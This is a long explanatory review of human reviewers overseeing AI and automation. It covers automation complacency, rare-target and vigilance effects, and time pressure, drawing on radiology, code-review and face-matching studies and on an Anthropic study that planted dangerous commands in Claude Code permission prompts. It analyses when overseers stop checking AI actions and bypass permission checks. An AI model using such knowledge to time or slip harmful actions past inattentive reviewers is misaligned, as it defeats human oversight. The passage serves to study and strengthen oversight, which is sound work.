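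In a classic flight-simulator study, *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had 40 people steer and manage fuel by hand while an automated routine watched for system malfunctions. Participants also had to catch any malfunctions the routine missed. The routine's reliability was constantly high or constantly low for some participants, and alternated between low and high every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, people with constant reliability detected the routine's failures much less often than people with variable reliability. When monitoring was the only task, participants detected failures very well regardless of the routine's reliability.

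These results fit the idea that people with other work to do stop checking automation that behaves predictably. High trust by itself explains them less well, because the constant conditions included consistently poor automation. Detection rates alone can't show whether participants looked less often or needed more evidence before reporting a failure.

In the running example, if checking less halves the reviewer's d′, the loss rises to about 4,040 even at the best threshold. That is before subtracting the value of the time saved.

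### Counting the AI's verdict as evidence

Suppose an automated checker labels each output "problem" or "fine" before the reviewer sees it. As with the automated alarm described earlier, the reviewer should need less evidence to flag an output labeled "problem" than one labeled "fine". Robinson and Sorkin (1985) called this the contingent-criterion model because the reviewer's criterion, or threshold for flagging, depends on the checker's label.

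An online supplement, *Calculating Optimal d′ for Aided Conditions*, sets out the formulas. Each threshold follows the usual cost-minimising rule, but the probability of a problem given the label replaces the base rate. The supplement treats both errors as equally bad. With unequal costs, the thresholds are

c₊ = ln{[P(sound | "problem") / P(problem | "problem")] × [cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss]} / d′

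c₋ = ln{[P(sound | "fine") / P(problem | "fine")] × [cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss]} / d′.

If the checker's own hit rate is H and its false-alarm rate is F, the reviewer's overall rates are

hit rate = H × Φ(d′/2 − c₊) + (1 − H) × Φ(d′/2 − c₋)

false-alarm rate = F × Φ(−d′/2 − c₊) + (1 − F) × Φ(−d′/2 − c₋).

Φ, the inverse of z, converts a position on the standard bell curve into the share of the area to its left. Each formula averages the reviewer's performance under the checker's two labels, weighted by how often the checker gives each.

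A reviewer is right to defer somewhat to a good checker. Suppose the checker in the running example labels 80 of the 100 problems and 495 of the 9,900 sound outputs "problem". An output labelled "problem" then has a 14% chance of being one, and an output labelled "fine" has a 0.2% chance. The reviewer's best thresholds are −1.04 after "problem" and 1.12 after "fine". With these thresholds, the reviewer catches 87 problems and raises about 420 false alarms, and the loss falls from 2,170 to about 1,050.

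The checker also labels 20 problems "fine". The reviewer catches 9 of them, but would have caught about 15 without the labels. A study that examined only these 20 problems would find that the checker had made the reviewer worse, although it had halved the total loss.

If the reviewer thinks the checker makes a tenth as many errors of each kind as it actually does, the thresholds move out to −2.30 and 2.30. The reviewer catches only 2 of the 20 problems labelled "fine" and accepts about 447 of the 495 wrong "problem" labels instead of 256. The loss rises to about 1,360, still far below the loss without the checker. But if the reviewer had the same faith in a checker that caught only half of the problems and wrongly flagged a fifth of the sound outputs, the loss would be about 4,050, nearly twice the loss without any checker.

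The next table compares these cases. The sizes of the mistaken beliefs and the fall in d′ are illustrative, so their order could change.

| Reviewer | Problems caught (of 100) | False alarms | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct beliefs, no checker | 74 | 890 | 2,170 |
| Believes 0.1% of outputs are problems | 31 | 62 | 3,510 |
| Checks less, so d′ falls to 1 | 43 | 1,170 | 4,040 |
| Gives the checker's labels the right weight | 87 | 420 | 1,050 |
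| Thinks the checker makes a tenth as many errors | 82 | 450 | 1,360 |
| Believes 10% of outputs are problems | 97 | 4,390 | 4,550 |

The formulas assume that the checker's mistakes are unrelated to the reviewer's, both among outputs with problems and among sound ones. If both miss the same subtle problems, the checker helps less than the table indicates, and a "fine" label deserves less weight.

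The supplement also gives an approximation by Meyer and Kuchar for the sensitivity that the two can reach together, when the checker's own threshold is the best one for the pair:

aided d′ = √(reviewer's d′² + checker's d′² − 0.3 × reviewer's d′ × checker's d′).

Suppose a reviewer and a checker each have a d′ of 2 and make unrelated mistakes. Together they would reach a d′ of about 2.6, or 2.8 if the reviewer could see how strong the checker's evidence was and not just its label.

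Often there is no separate checker, and the reviewer judges an AI's own proposals. When a coding agent proposes a command, it implies that the command is fine. Because this implied approval is the same for every command, it can't help the reviewer tell good commands from bad ones, and deferring to it has the same effect as believing that problems are rare. Deference has a distinct effect if the agent also reports how confident it is, or if the AI gives different answers to different cases, as a diagnostic system does.

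### Radiologists with wrong suggestions

The most striking evidence that reviewers defer to AI comes from diagnostic systems. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and assigned each a BI-RADS category, a standard grade of how suspicious the image looks. An AI system appeared to suggest a category for each image. The suggestions for the first 10 mammograms were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

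| Experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These figures can be treated as hits and false alarms if correcting a wrong suggestion counts as a hit and departing from a right one counts as a false alarm. Inexperienced readers departed from 20.3% of the right suggestions and corrected 19.8% of the wrong ones, which gives a d′ of about zero. For very experienced readers, d′ is about 0.8 and c about 0.5. These estimates of d′ are probably too low, because they count a reader who rejected a wrong suggestion but chose another wrong category as having missed the error. Even so, the inexperienced readers' corrections look little better than chance.

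The experiment compared right AI suggestions with wrong ones, not reading with AI and without it, so it doesn't show how many of the 12 cases the radiologists would have got wrong on their own. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, adds that the AI was simulated, that it was wrong far more often than systems in clinical use, and that no patient depended on the readings. In his view, the study shows that wrong advice can sway radiologists but doesn't measure how large the effect is in practice.

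AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes an eye-tracking study led by Yan Chen at the University of Nottingham. Ten readers judged 60 cases without AI, then again six weeks later with a commercial system that marked suspicious regions. In the 14 cases where the system had missed a cancer, the median share of cancers that readers detected fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it.

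Readers' gaze changed much less than their detection rate. On the cancers that the AI missed, readers using it made about 6% fewer fixations per second, and each fixation was about 4% shorter. These differences seem too small to explain why detection nearly halved, so deference to the AI is a better explanation than less looking. However, averages over a whole image could hide a larger loss of attention where the cancer was.

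The drop from 71% to 39% doesn't prove that readers trusted the AI too much, because in the running example even a reviewer who gives the checker's labels exactly the right weight catches fewer of the problems it labels "fine". To judge whether the readers did, we would need to know how much the AI helped on the cases it got right, and how often it gets cases right in ordinary screening.

In the same study, readers did better with AI even on the 14 healthy cases it had wrongly marked, which simple deference wouldn't explain. They correctly cleared these cases 39% of the time with AI and 21% without it. Each mark came with a score, and in one of these cases the scores were 35%, 35% and 10%. Six of the 10 readers wrongly marked something in that case without AI, but only two did with it. Perhaps the low scores reassured readers who would have been suspicious without AI.

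Wrong AI findings can also create false alarms about patients. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers judged 20 brain scans with and without AI. When the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers rated 23.3% of the scans as unremarkable, compared with 63.3% of the same scans without AI. Very experienced readers rated 63.3% as unremarkable both with and without AI. A reader who accepts a false finding raises a false alarm about the patient, but has also missed an error in the AI's output. Too much trust in the AI causes readers to miss its errors, whether it reports a problem that isn't there or overlooks a real one.

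People follow advice too readily from other people as well as from machines. Sánchez describes an experiment in which physicians received the same incorrect advice, attributed either to an AI or to a human expert. The advice impaired their diagnoses by a similar amount in both cases.

### Is it complacent to stop checking?

Researchers often use "complacency" to mean the failure to monitor reliable automation. Raja Parasuraman, who led the flight-simulator study, later wrote a review with the psychologist Dietrich Manzey that treats complacency as a failing of attention. They wrote that people with several tasks shift attention away from the automated one and monitor it less well than they should.

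The engineering psychologist Neville Moray argued that a missed failure doesn't show that anyone monitored badly. Checking takes time from other work, so someone who checks a reliable system at the best possible rate will still miss some failures. Moray and Inagaki (2000), quoted in Aerossurance's *Complacency*, warn that to speak of "complacency" is to blame the operator for behaviour that "may rather be the fault of poor systems design".

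Suppose a check takes one minute and catches 90% of problems, and each missed problem loses 500 minutes. Checking saves time overall only if more than one output in 450 has a problem. If one in 100 does, each one-minute check prevents an average loss of 4.5 minutes. If only one in 1,000 does, never checking loses the least time, even though the reviewer will catch no problems. But choosing that policy requires knowing the rate. Showing with 95% confidence that it is below one in 450 would take about 1,350 thorough audits in a row without finding a problem, so a reviewer who stops checking after 50 good outputs doesn't have enough evidence to justify stopping.

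Both sides can explain the flight-simulator results. People monitored well when they had no other tasks, which may have been because nothing distracted them or because monitoring took no time from other work. They also monitored variable automation better, perhaps because they were more alert or because they were responding sensibly to a system that had just changed.

*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* tested for complacency by calculating how often a person in such a simulation should look at the automated task, then applying the calculation to data from earlier experiments. People with constant, highly reliable automation used a less efficient monitoring strategy than others, which counts against the claim that they were monitoring optimally. But their monitoring became more efficient over time, whereas complacency should have made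 it worse.

Checking less as the AI improves could also count as either a lapse or good sense, depending on the model of good monitoring. In the sampling model, the best strategy was the same however reliable the automation was, whereas in Lijo's model a worker should check less as the AI improves.

To decide whether a group of reviewers is complacent, researchers would need to record how often the reviewers check the AI's output, how much time each check takes, what other work it displaces, and how likely it is to reveal a problem. They would also need to know the AI's true failure rate, what the reviewers had reason to believe about that rate, and how much harm a missed problem causes. They could then compare the reviewers' actual checking with the best schedule. The estimate of harm must include harm to other people, or the schedule may be best only for the reviewer.

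A stronger test would change those quantities one at a time. Reviewers who ration their checks sensibly should check more when misses do more harm, when checking takes less effort, or when they learn that the AI has become less reliable. If their attention has drifted, these changes should matter much less. Lijo suggests a similar test for a study in which consultants using GPT-4 worked faster but gave more wrong answers. The consultants may have trusted the AI too much, or they may have acted sensibly given their belief that little was at stake. Varying the stakes, or telling participants the AI's error rate, could separate the two explanations.

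Eye tracking would also help distinguish errors that reviewers never looked at from errors they looked at but didn't recognise. A reviewer who never opened the file containing the error may have taken a reasonable gamble, but a rational decision to limit checking can't explain why a reviewer missed an error they looked at.

### Too little trust

A reviewer who believes that 10% of outputs are problems, when only 1% are, sets the threshold at −0.86. In the running example, they catch 97 of the 100 problems but flag about 4,390 sound outputs. Their loss is 4,550, close to the 5,000 from passing everything unread. Overestimating the base rate tenfold does more harm here than underestimating it tenfold, but which is worse depends on how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm. If a miss were 500 times as bad, underestimating would lead to a loss of about 13,700 and overestimating to about 8,400.

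In Lijo's model, trusting the AI too little does much less harm than trusting it too much. If a worker believes the defect rate is 1/m of its true value, and would do at least a little checking whether they used that rate or the true one, the loss per draft is κ(m − 1 − ln m) minutes. With κ at 5 minutes, the loss is about 33 minutes per draft if the worker believes the defect rate is a tenth of its true value, and about 7 if they believe it is ten times its true value. Lijo concludes that it is better to err on the side of paranoia.

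The difference arises because the distrustful person in Lijo's model spends longer looking and never rejects a sound draft, while the one in the running example looks no harder than before but objects on weaker evidence. An instruction to be sceptical could therefore help if it leads reviewers to check more, or harm if it leads them straight to objections.

Distrust can also make people ignore a useful aid. Parasuraman and Riley, in *Humans and Automation*, call this disuse, and call excessive reliance misuse. They trace disuse largely to false alarms, which are often frequent because designers set an alarm's threshold without considering how rare the dangerous condition is. The checker in the running example has a false-alarm rate of only 5%, but 86% of its "problem" labels are wrong. A reviewer who decides it is worthless and ignores it will have a loss of 2,170, about twice the loss they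 could have by using it well.

Peters and colleagues treat trust and distrust as separate dimensions, so someone can trust a system and still be wary of it. They expected this wariness to show up as more visual attention to wrong AI outputs. In their second experiment, 51 students saw simple shapes with mock AI classifications and paid no more attention to the wrong classifications than to the right ones. They paid more attention to shapes that were harder to classify. When both classifications on the screen were wrong, the students could take in less visual information overall, with no sign that this helped them judge the classifications.

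## What happens over a long run of harmless outputs?

A reviewer's trust in an AI often grows as one harmless output follows another. Laboratory studies have found that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare (the low-prevalence effect) and detect fewer targets the longer they keep watch (the vigilance decrement). Both effects could make a developer who has just approved 50 harmless commands more likely to miss a harmful one.

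### Rare targets

Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues described the low-prevalence effect in 2005. Their participants missed 7% of targets when half of the displays contained a target and 30% when only 1% did, as *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025) recounts.

In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each compared searches where roughly half of the displays contained a target to searches where 1–30% did. When targets were rare, people's threshold for reporting one was 1.8 standard deviations higher, a very large effect, while sensitivity didn't reliably change. The true shift is probably smaller. Shifts were larger in small studies than in big ones, which can happen when weak results go unpublished, and fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons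 came with enough data to include.

According to a leading account of the effect, when targets are rare, people want more evidence before they call something a target, and they also give up searching sooner. Habit may also contribute, because someone who has pressed the "nothing there" key many times in a row may press it again before noticing the target.

In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe tested the effect in a working hospital. Over nine months, they slipped 100 mammograms, half of them with cancer, into the normal workload of a breast-screening service. With these added, about 1% of the mammograms in the workload showed cancer. Fourteen radiologists read the planted cases, one radiologist per case. Nine months after this phase ended, six of the radiologists read all 100 cases in a laboratory session. The last two rows of the table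 were calculated from the published error rates.

| | Clinic (about 1% with cancer) | Laboratory (50% with cancer) |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed | 30% | 12% |
| Healthy cases flagged | 20% | 27% |
| d′ | 1.37 | 1.79 |
| c | 0.16 | −0.28 |

If all the decisions were independent, the 95% interval would be about 0.15 to 0.73 for the difference of 0.44 in c, and about −0.2 to 1.0 for the difference of 0.42 in d′. The study therefore supports a higher threshold in the clinic but can't show whether sensitivity was also lower. The settings differed in more than prevalence. Evans and colleagues argue that radiologists should have been more motivated in the clinic, where they believed the patients were real. But flagging a healthy case in the laboratory didn't lead to needless follow-up, which could have lowered the threshold there.

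How often reviewers miss a problem may depend on how rare that kind of problem is, as well as on how common problems are overall. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 illegal items. They spotted 92% of targets that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Similarly, a code reviewer who catches careless errors every day could miss a rare change that leaks a password.

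### When misses never come to light

In the studies that Caruso and colleagues combined, the threshold shift was about one standard deviation larger when participants learned after every trial whether they had been right. When targets are rare, that feedback mostly confirms that there was nothing to find. Without feedback, people may suspect that they are missing targets and become more willing to report one.

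In *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, Cox (2026) had people do the same letter search with or without feedback, with a target in either 80% or 20% of displays. The 106 people who got feedback missed more targets when targets were rare. The 98 who got no feedback didn't reliably miss more when targets were rare, but they raised more false alarms. Their behaviour resembles prevalence-induced concept change, in which people broaden a category as examples become scarce. A moderator who rarely sees threatening messages might, for instance, begin to flag merely rude ones.

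Few reviewers of AI outputs learn whether each decision was right, so their threshold may rise less than it does in many experiments. However, they often get something that looks like feedback. If a developer approves a command and nothing visibly breaks, the command may have been harmless, or it may have leaked data unnoticed.

Suppose a reviewer learns the truth about every output they flag, never hears about the problems they miss, and estimates the base rate from the problems they catch. In the running example, they catch 74 of 100 problems and so put the base rate at 0.74% instead of 1%. They then adjust their threshold to suit this lower estimate, catch fewer problems, and lower the estimate again. For a reviewer with a d′ of 2, the catch rate settles at about 68 in 100. A reviewer with a d′ of 1 catches 43, then 15, then 2, and soon flags almost nothing. Real reviewers don't update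 this mechanically, but the example shows how someone who is already weak at detecting problems could end up missing nearly all of them if they never learn about their misses.

### Wandering minds

In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) challenge the idea that a higher threshold explains most of the low-prevalence effect. Sixty people searched for a T among Ls in 1,420 displays, without feedback. The T appeared in 10% of displays for one group and 50% for the other. After a quarter of the trials, the researchers asked participants whether they had just been thinking about the search or something else.

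People missed more targets when their minds had wandered. On trials with a target, minds also wandered more often in the group that rarely saw targets. Once a statistical model included mind wandering, adding the frequency of targets usually did little to improve its predictions.

This result is probably weaker evidence against the threshold account than it appears. Mind wandering led to more false alarms as well as more misses, but false alarms in this experiment were less common when targets were rare, so mind wandering can't be the whole explanation. Each participant also saw only one level of prevalence, so the models' separate baseline accuracy for each participant could have absorbed some of the effect of rarity. Dewis and colleagues conclude that prevalence probably has some direct effect too. They also suspect that their questions kept drawing people's attention back to the task,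 in which case minds would wander more in ordinary work.

### Time on watch

Laboratory research on the vigilance decrement began with Norman Mackworth in 1948. People watched a clock-like pointer for an occasional double step, and they detected fewer of them after the first half hour. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) recounts that Mackworth could reduce or eliminate the decline with a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance. Urging people to be especially attentive had no effect.

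Researchers have disagreed about why detection declines over a watch since they first applied signal detection theory to the problem. In 1963, Broadbent and Gregory reported that the threshold rose, while Jane Mackworth and Taylor reported that sensitivity fell. Parasuraman proposed in 1979 that sensitivity falls only when events come quickly and people must compare each one with a standard held in memory. In 1995, See and colleagues analysed 138 experimental conditions and found that sensitivity fell in the vast majority, including many with slower or easier tasks.

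Much of that apparent loss could be an artefact. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025), in *Beyond detection rate*, explain that people raise very few false alarms in typical vigilance tasks. If the false-alarm rate starts near zero, a higher threshold can't visibly lower it, so only the hit rate seems to change.

For example, suppose a watcher's d′ stays at 3.5 while their threshold, c, rises from 1.0 to 1.5. Their hit rate falls from 77% to 60%, and their false-alarm rate falls from 0.3% to 0.06%. In a test with 100 sound cases per period, they will most likely raise no false alarms in either period. The log-linear correction counts zero false alarms as a rate of 0.5% both times. The calculated d′ therefore falls by 0.5 and the calculated c rises by only 0.25, although the true d′ hasn't changed and the true c has risen by 0.5.

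Thomson and colleagues tested this by making false alarms more likely. Participants watched a stream of words, looking for names of four-legged creatures. For one group, the other words included some names of creatures without four legs, which were easier to mistake for targets. When the researchers analyzed only responses to the targets and these lures, they found that the threshold rose over time but sensitivity didn't fall.

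Lapses of attention are a third possible cause. McCarley and Yamani varied the strength of the signal and compared people's response curves early and late in the task. They found lower sensitivity, a higher threshold and more lapses. When other researchers applied the method to a larger dataset, lapses accounted for the apparent loss of sensitivity. Klein and Feltmate conclude that lapses and very low false-alarm rates can mimic a loss of sensitivity, but that the loss may be real in some tasks. Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026), in *Advances in vigilance research*, still consider the cause of the decrement a central open question.

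The classic experiments don't match much AI review well, because their signals vanish within moments. Broadbent concluded in 1971 that detection doesn't decline when signals stay in view. A permission prompt waits until the developer answers, and a code change stays open until someone reviews it. The low-prevalence effect is a better guide to both, since it appears even when people can look for as long as they like. Someone watching an agent's actions scroll past in real time is closer to Mackworth's participants.

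### One dangerous command per session

The 1,053 paid testers in Anthropic's August 2026 study refused 13.6% of the planted dangerous commands. They refused about 17% of those that came early in the session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other prompts.

Anthropic also reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, and takes this as a sign that many click through by reflex. The approval rate alone is weak evidence for that, because if fewer than 3% of commands are problems, even a perfect reviewer would approve more than 97% of them.

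The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, so they do object to some of what it proposes. But a developer can reject a harmless plan because they want to build something else or build it differently, and plans may also contain more mistakes than single commands do. People's settings are stronger evidence of impatience with prompts, since 62% of users have at some point bypassed permission checks or chosen "don't ask again" for shell commands.

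Anthropic published no false-alarm rate for the testers, so the next table uses 3%, the share of prompts that ordinary users reject, as a stand-in for the early rate. It compares three ways the hit rate could then have fallen from 17% to 5%.

| | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the session | 17% | 3% | 0.93 | 1.42 |
| Late: weaker detection, same false alarms | 5% | 3% | 0.24 | 1.76 |
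| Late: higher threshold, same sensitivity | 5% | 0.5% | 0.93 | 2.11 |
| Late: 71% more prompts go unread | 5% | 0.9% | 0.73 | 2.01 |

In the last row, testers review 29% of prompts as they did at the start and approve the rest without reading them. All three explanations fit the published hit rates exactly.

A higher threshold could also be a reasonable response to experience. A tester might start out expecting one dangerous command in 20 and give that expectation as much weight as 20 observed prompts. After 50 harmless prompts, the cost-minimising rule would raise this tester's threshold by about 1.4, twice the increase in the third row.

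The 3% is also an unreliable stand-in because it includes commands that users were right to reject, and it comes from people working on their own projects, averaged over whole sessions. The testers' early d′ would be about 1.4 if their early false-alarm rate was really 1%, but only about 0.3 if it was 10%.

The testers' answers could narrow this down. Those who met the dangerous command late had already answered at least 50 ordinary prompts, and those answers would give the missing rate, which is how often they refused harmless prompts. Thirty refusals per 1,000 harmless prompts would point to weaker detection, and about five would point to a higher threshold for refusing. If testers were leaving prompts unread, the rate would be nine per 1,000, and telling nine from five would take several thousand prompts.

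The commands were clearly dangerous, so the most plausible explanation for the low overall hit rate seems to be that many testers didn't read them. If testers who read such a command refuse it nine times in ten, then about 19% of testers read the command when it came early in the session and about 6% when it came late. But the testers worked in an environment built for the study, where none of their own files were at risk, so some may have read the command and approved it anyway. Others may have been more careful than usual because they knew they were being evaluated, though not on what.

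The decline during the session is also uncertain because each tester met only one dangerous command, so the 17% and the 5% come from different people. People who approve everything quickly may get through more prompts, and the late group could have contained more of them from the start. Randomly choosing when the command appeared wouldn't fully solve this if only fast or persistent testers reached 50 prompts. The uncertainty also depends on the size of the late group. With 100 testers, the 95% interval around 5% would run from about 2% to 11%.

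### Four hundred reviewers of AI-written code

Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed individual reviewers for longer in *Habituation at the Gate*. They studied 11,429 reviews made over seven months of 2025 by 400 people, each of whom had reviewed at least ten code changes written by AI agents for public software projects. A reviewer could approve a change, request changes or only comment.

Approval rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. Between the first and last tenths of reviewers' histories, comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review, and requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. Overall, 52% of reviewers became more approving, 28% became less so, and the rest stayed the same.

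Approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June, which makes a general drift towards leniency unlikely. But this comparison is by calendar month and doesn't follow the same reviewers across both kinds of code. Only 26 reviewers had reviewed enough AI-written code in both periods to allow that.

Yu and colleagues think the best explanation is habituation, in which reviewers inspect less after repeated good experiences and begin to approve by reflex. Their main evidence is that reviewers whose approval rate rose by more than ten percentage points wrote about 0.5 fewer comments per review, while those with steady approval rates wrote about as many as before. The researchers argue that justified confidence alone would have led reviewers to approve more without inspecting less.

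That argument isn't convincing. Reviewers often comment because they want something changed, so better code would lead to more approvals and fewer comments. The effect would be largest for reviewers whose agents had improved most. Justified confidence can also reduce inspection, as it does in Lijo's model.

The other evidence is mixed. The changes stayed about the same size, so reviewers weren't approving more because the changes had become shorter. Approval was more closely tied to a reviewer's experience than to the date, which suggests that better models don't explain everything. But the later code may still have been better, since experienced reviewers could have learned to give agents clearer tasks, and all four main agents received updates during 2025. The median response time also rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, but this includes the time a change spent waiting and doesn't show how long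 anyone read.

Without a measure of code quality, a rise in approval from 30.1% to 36.8% could reflect better code or more lenient reviewers. Suppose reviewers at first approve 60% of sound changes and 10% of flawed ones. An approval rate of 30.1% then implies that about 40% of changes are sound. If only the code improved, the sound share would have to reach 54% to produce the higher approval rate, and the number of approved flaws per 100 changes would fall from about 6 to 5. If only the reviewers changed, they could produce the same rate by approving 69% of sound changes and 15% of flawed ones, and the number of approved flaws per 100 changes would rise from about 6 to 9.

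The steady reversal rate at the company where developers doubled their output is only weak evidence that reviewers' confidence was justified. A stronger test would follow the mammography study and give reviewers flawed changes of known difficulty both early and late in their experience with an agent. If they caught fewer of the later ones, better code couldn't explain the drop.

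## Do hurried reviewers lean more on the AI?

Reviewers are often hurried and trusting at the same time, and a deadline may change how much weight they give the AI's verdict. Statisticians call this an interaction. One prediction is that hurried reviewers will lean on the AI more, because haste weakens their own evidence but leaves the AI's verdict as good as before. *Stress and Motivation on Reliance Decisions With Automation* (2023) argues that people under stress may also fall back on intuition when deciding whether to rely on a machine.

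The rival prediction is that time pressure and advice have separate effects that add together. A deadline would then reduce people's accuracy by the same amount with or without advice, and advice would influence them equally whether or not they were hurried.

### When leaning on the AI helps

Take again the automated checker that labels 80 of the 100 problems and 495 of the 9,900 sound outputs "problem". The best gap between the reviewer's threshold after "fine" (c₋) and after "problem" (c₊) is

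c₋ − c₊ = ln{[H × (1 − F)] / [F × (1 − H)]} / d′,

where H and F are the checker's own hit and false-alarm rates. For a reviewer with a d′ of 2, the gap is about 2.2. If haste halves d′, the gap doubles to 4.3, and the label decides far more of the cases.

| Who decides | Problems caught (of 100) | Caught among the 20 labelled "fine" | False alarms | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unhurried reviewer | 87 | 9 | 420 | 1,050 |
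| Hurried reviewer, same thresholds as before | 80 | 5 | 840 | 1,820 |
| Hurried reviewer, best thresholds | 80 | 1 | 500 | 1,470 |
| The labels alone | 80 | 0 | 495 | 1,495 |

Without the checker, the same fall in d′ raises the loss from 2,170 to 4,040. With it, a reviewer who relies more on the labels limits the rise to about 420, so doing this is sensible. But this reviewer now catches about 1 of the 20 problems that the checker missed, down from 9, and accepts 467 of its 495 wrong "problem" labels, up from 256. An organisation that employs reviewers to catch the checker's mistakes therefore gets almost no benefit from them.

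Leaning on the AI also helps only if the AI is accurate enough. Suppose the checker caught only half of the problems and wrongly flagged a fifth of the sound outputs. A hurried reviewer who copied its labels would then have a loss of 4,480, compared with 4,040 for one who ignored them.

### Faces shown for two, five or ten seconds

Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, tested the first prediction directly. They asked 129 people whether two photographs showed the same person. Each pair disappeared after 2, 5 or 10 seconds. Participants gave a first answer, saw the verdict of a simulated facial recognition system, and then gave a final answer. They knew that the system was right on 92.3% of pairs. Only the time to view the photographs was limited. Participants could take as long as they liked to give both answers and to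 consider the system's advice.

The first row below was calculated from the paper's averages.

| | 2 seconds | 5 seconds | 10 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before advice | 62.8% | 65.5% | 67.6% |
| Accuracy after advice | 77.6% | 79.3% | 79.8% |
| Trials on which people changed their answer | 17.7% | 17.0% | 14.8% |

Advice raised accuracy by 14.8 percentage points at two seconds and 12.2 at ten, a statistically reliable difference. But hurried people also made more mistakes for the advice to correct. The number of changed answers divided by the number of wrong first answers was about 48% at two seconds, 49% at five and 46% at ten. This measure is rough because some people changed a right answer to a wrong one, but it suggests that people yielded to the system about as readily at all three time limits and disagreed with it more often when they had seen less.

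People may not have realised how much worse they did with less time. They switched to the system's answer on 30% of the trials where they had called their first answer a guess, but on only 7% of those where they had been "definitely" sure. Their confidence was similar at all three viewing times, so they had no obvious reason to give the system more weight after two seconds than after ten.

The system was wrong on only two pairs in each condition. On those pairs, advice reduced people's accuracy by 44.4% of its starting level at two seconds, 45.3% at five and 31.1% at ten. The difference between conditions was not significant (p = 0.29), so it doesn't establish that people resist wrong advice less under time pressure. Hurried people also started out less accurate on these pairs, so the same drop is a larger percentage for them, which explains part of the pattern.

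The result also doesn't show that haste is harmless here, because the experiment was too small. It had roughly 115 cases per condition in which the first answer was correct and the system was wrong, and it would have needed about 210 to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between 44% and 31%.

Over the whole experiment, people switched from a wrong answer to the system's right one 1,513 times, and from a right answer to its wrong one 138 times. Switching therefore helped overall, unless an error taken from the system does more than 11 times as much harm as an error it corrects. Accepting every verdict would have given an accuracy of 92.3%, far above what people achieved at any pace, but nobody would have stopped an impostor whom the system had passed.

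### Advice before or after the person's own judgement

In face matching, people gave their own answer before they saw the advice. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2024) compared that arrangement with showing the advice from the start. Participants solved logic puzzles, using a sick alien's symptoms and a set of rules to choose its medicine. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a second-best one 20% and a wrong one 20%. With half credit for second-best answers, it scored 70%.

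In the second of two experiments, 316 people worked on puzzles for 20 minutes with either no timer or two timers. One timer counted down the whole session, and the other showed a suggested limit of 60 seconds per puzzle, which people could exceed. Over-reliance is the share of the AI's wrong or second-best recommendations that people adopted. Each cell gives the figure without timers, then with them.

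| AI advice | Time per puzzle | Accuracy score | Over-reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86 → 44 seconds | 66% → 51% | – |
| Before own judgement | 76 → 41 seconds | 77% → 74% | 41% → 59% |
| After own judgement | 79 → 55 seconds | 79% → 76% | 36% → 44% |

Timers lowered people's accuracy by 15 points without advice and by only 3 with it. Hurried people scored far below the AI on their own, so relying on it helped them overall. But when they saw the advice first, they corrected only 41% of its flawed recommendations, compared with 59% without timers. This is the clearest evidence that haste weakens the check on an AI's errors. The study's three measures don't include how often people rejected the *best* medicine, so the drop could mean that hurried people were less willing to object, worse at spotting errors, or both.

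Time pressure raised over-reliance by 18 points when advice came first and by 8 when it came second. The difference between those rises is 10 points, with a 95% interval of about −7 to 27 based on the published standard errors. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that judging first protects people from the effect of haste, although hurried people who judged first over-relied less than those who saw the advice first.

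Other results from the same work are less consistent. In the second experiment, another group received advice before judging, after judging or not at all, chosen at random for each puzzle. Their over-reliance was 44% with timers and 50% without. In the first experiment, 159 people alternated between five-minute blocks with and without timers. Over-reliance on advice shown before judging was 56% with timers and 51% without, which was not a reliable difference. People who had worked with a timer stayed fast after it was removed, which may have hidden an effect.

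Time pressure can also make people rely less on the AI. Swaroop and colleagues describe a study by Cao and colleagues in which people made their own judgement before seeing an AI's answer. Giving people less time to revise their judgement usually made them follow the AI less. Considering advice takes time, and someone who has already answered can save that time by keeping their original answer.

Participants also differed a good deal. Even with timers, those who over-relied less in the first half of the session scored higher in the second half than the AI or unaided people. Those who over-relied more outscored unaided people but not the AI. The AI gave a reason that participants could check against the rules on the screen. Many real AI outputs don't include one.

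### Pathologists with ten seconds per image

The best evidence from professionals is in *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* by Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024). They asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. In each round, half of the images had a ten-second countdown. These images blurred after 7.5 seconds, but late answers still counted.

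The researchers measured the weight that each expert gave the advice as

|final − first| / (|final − AI| + |final − first|),

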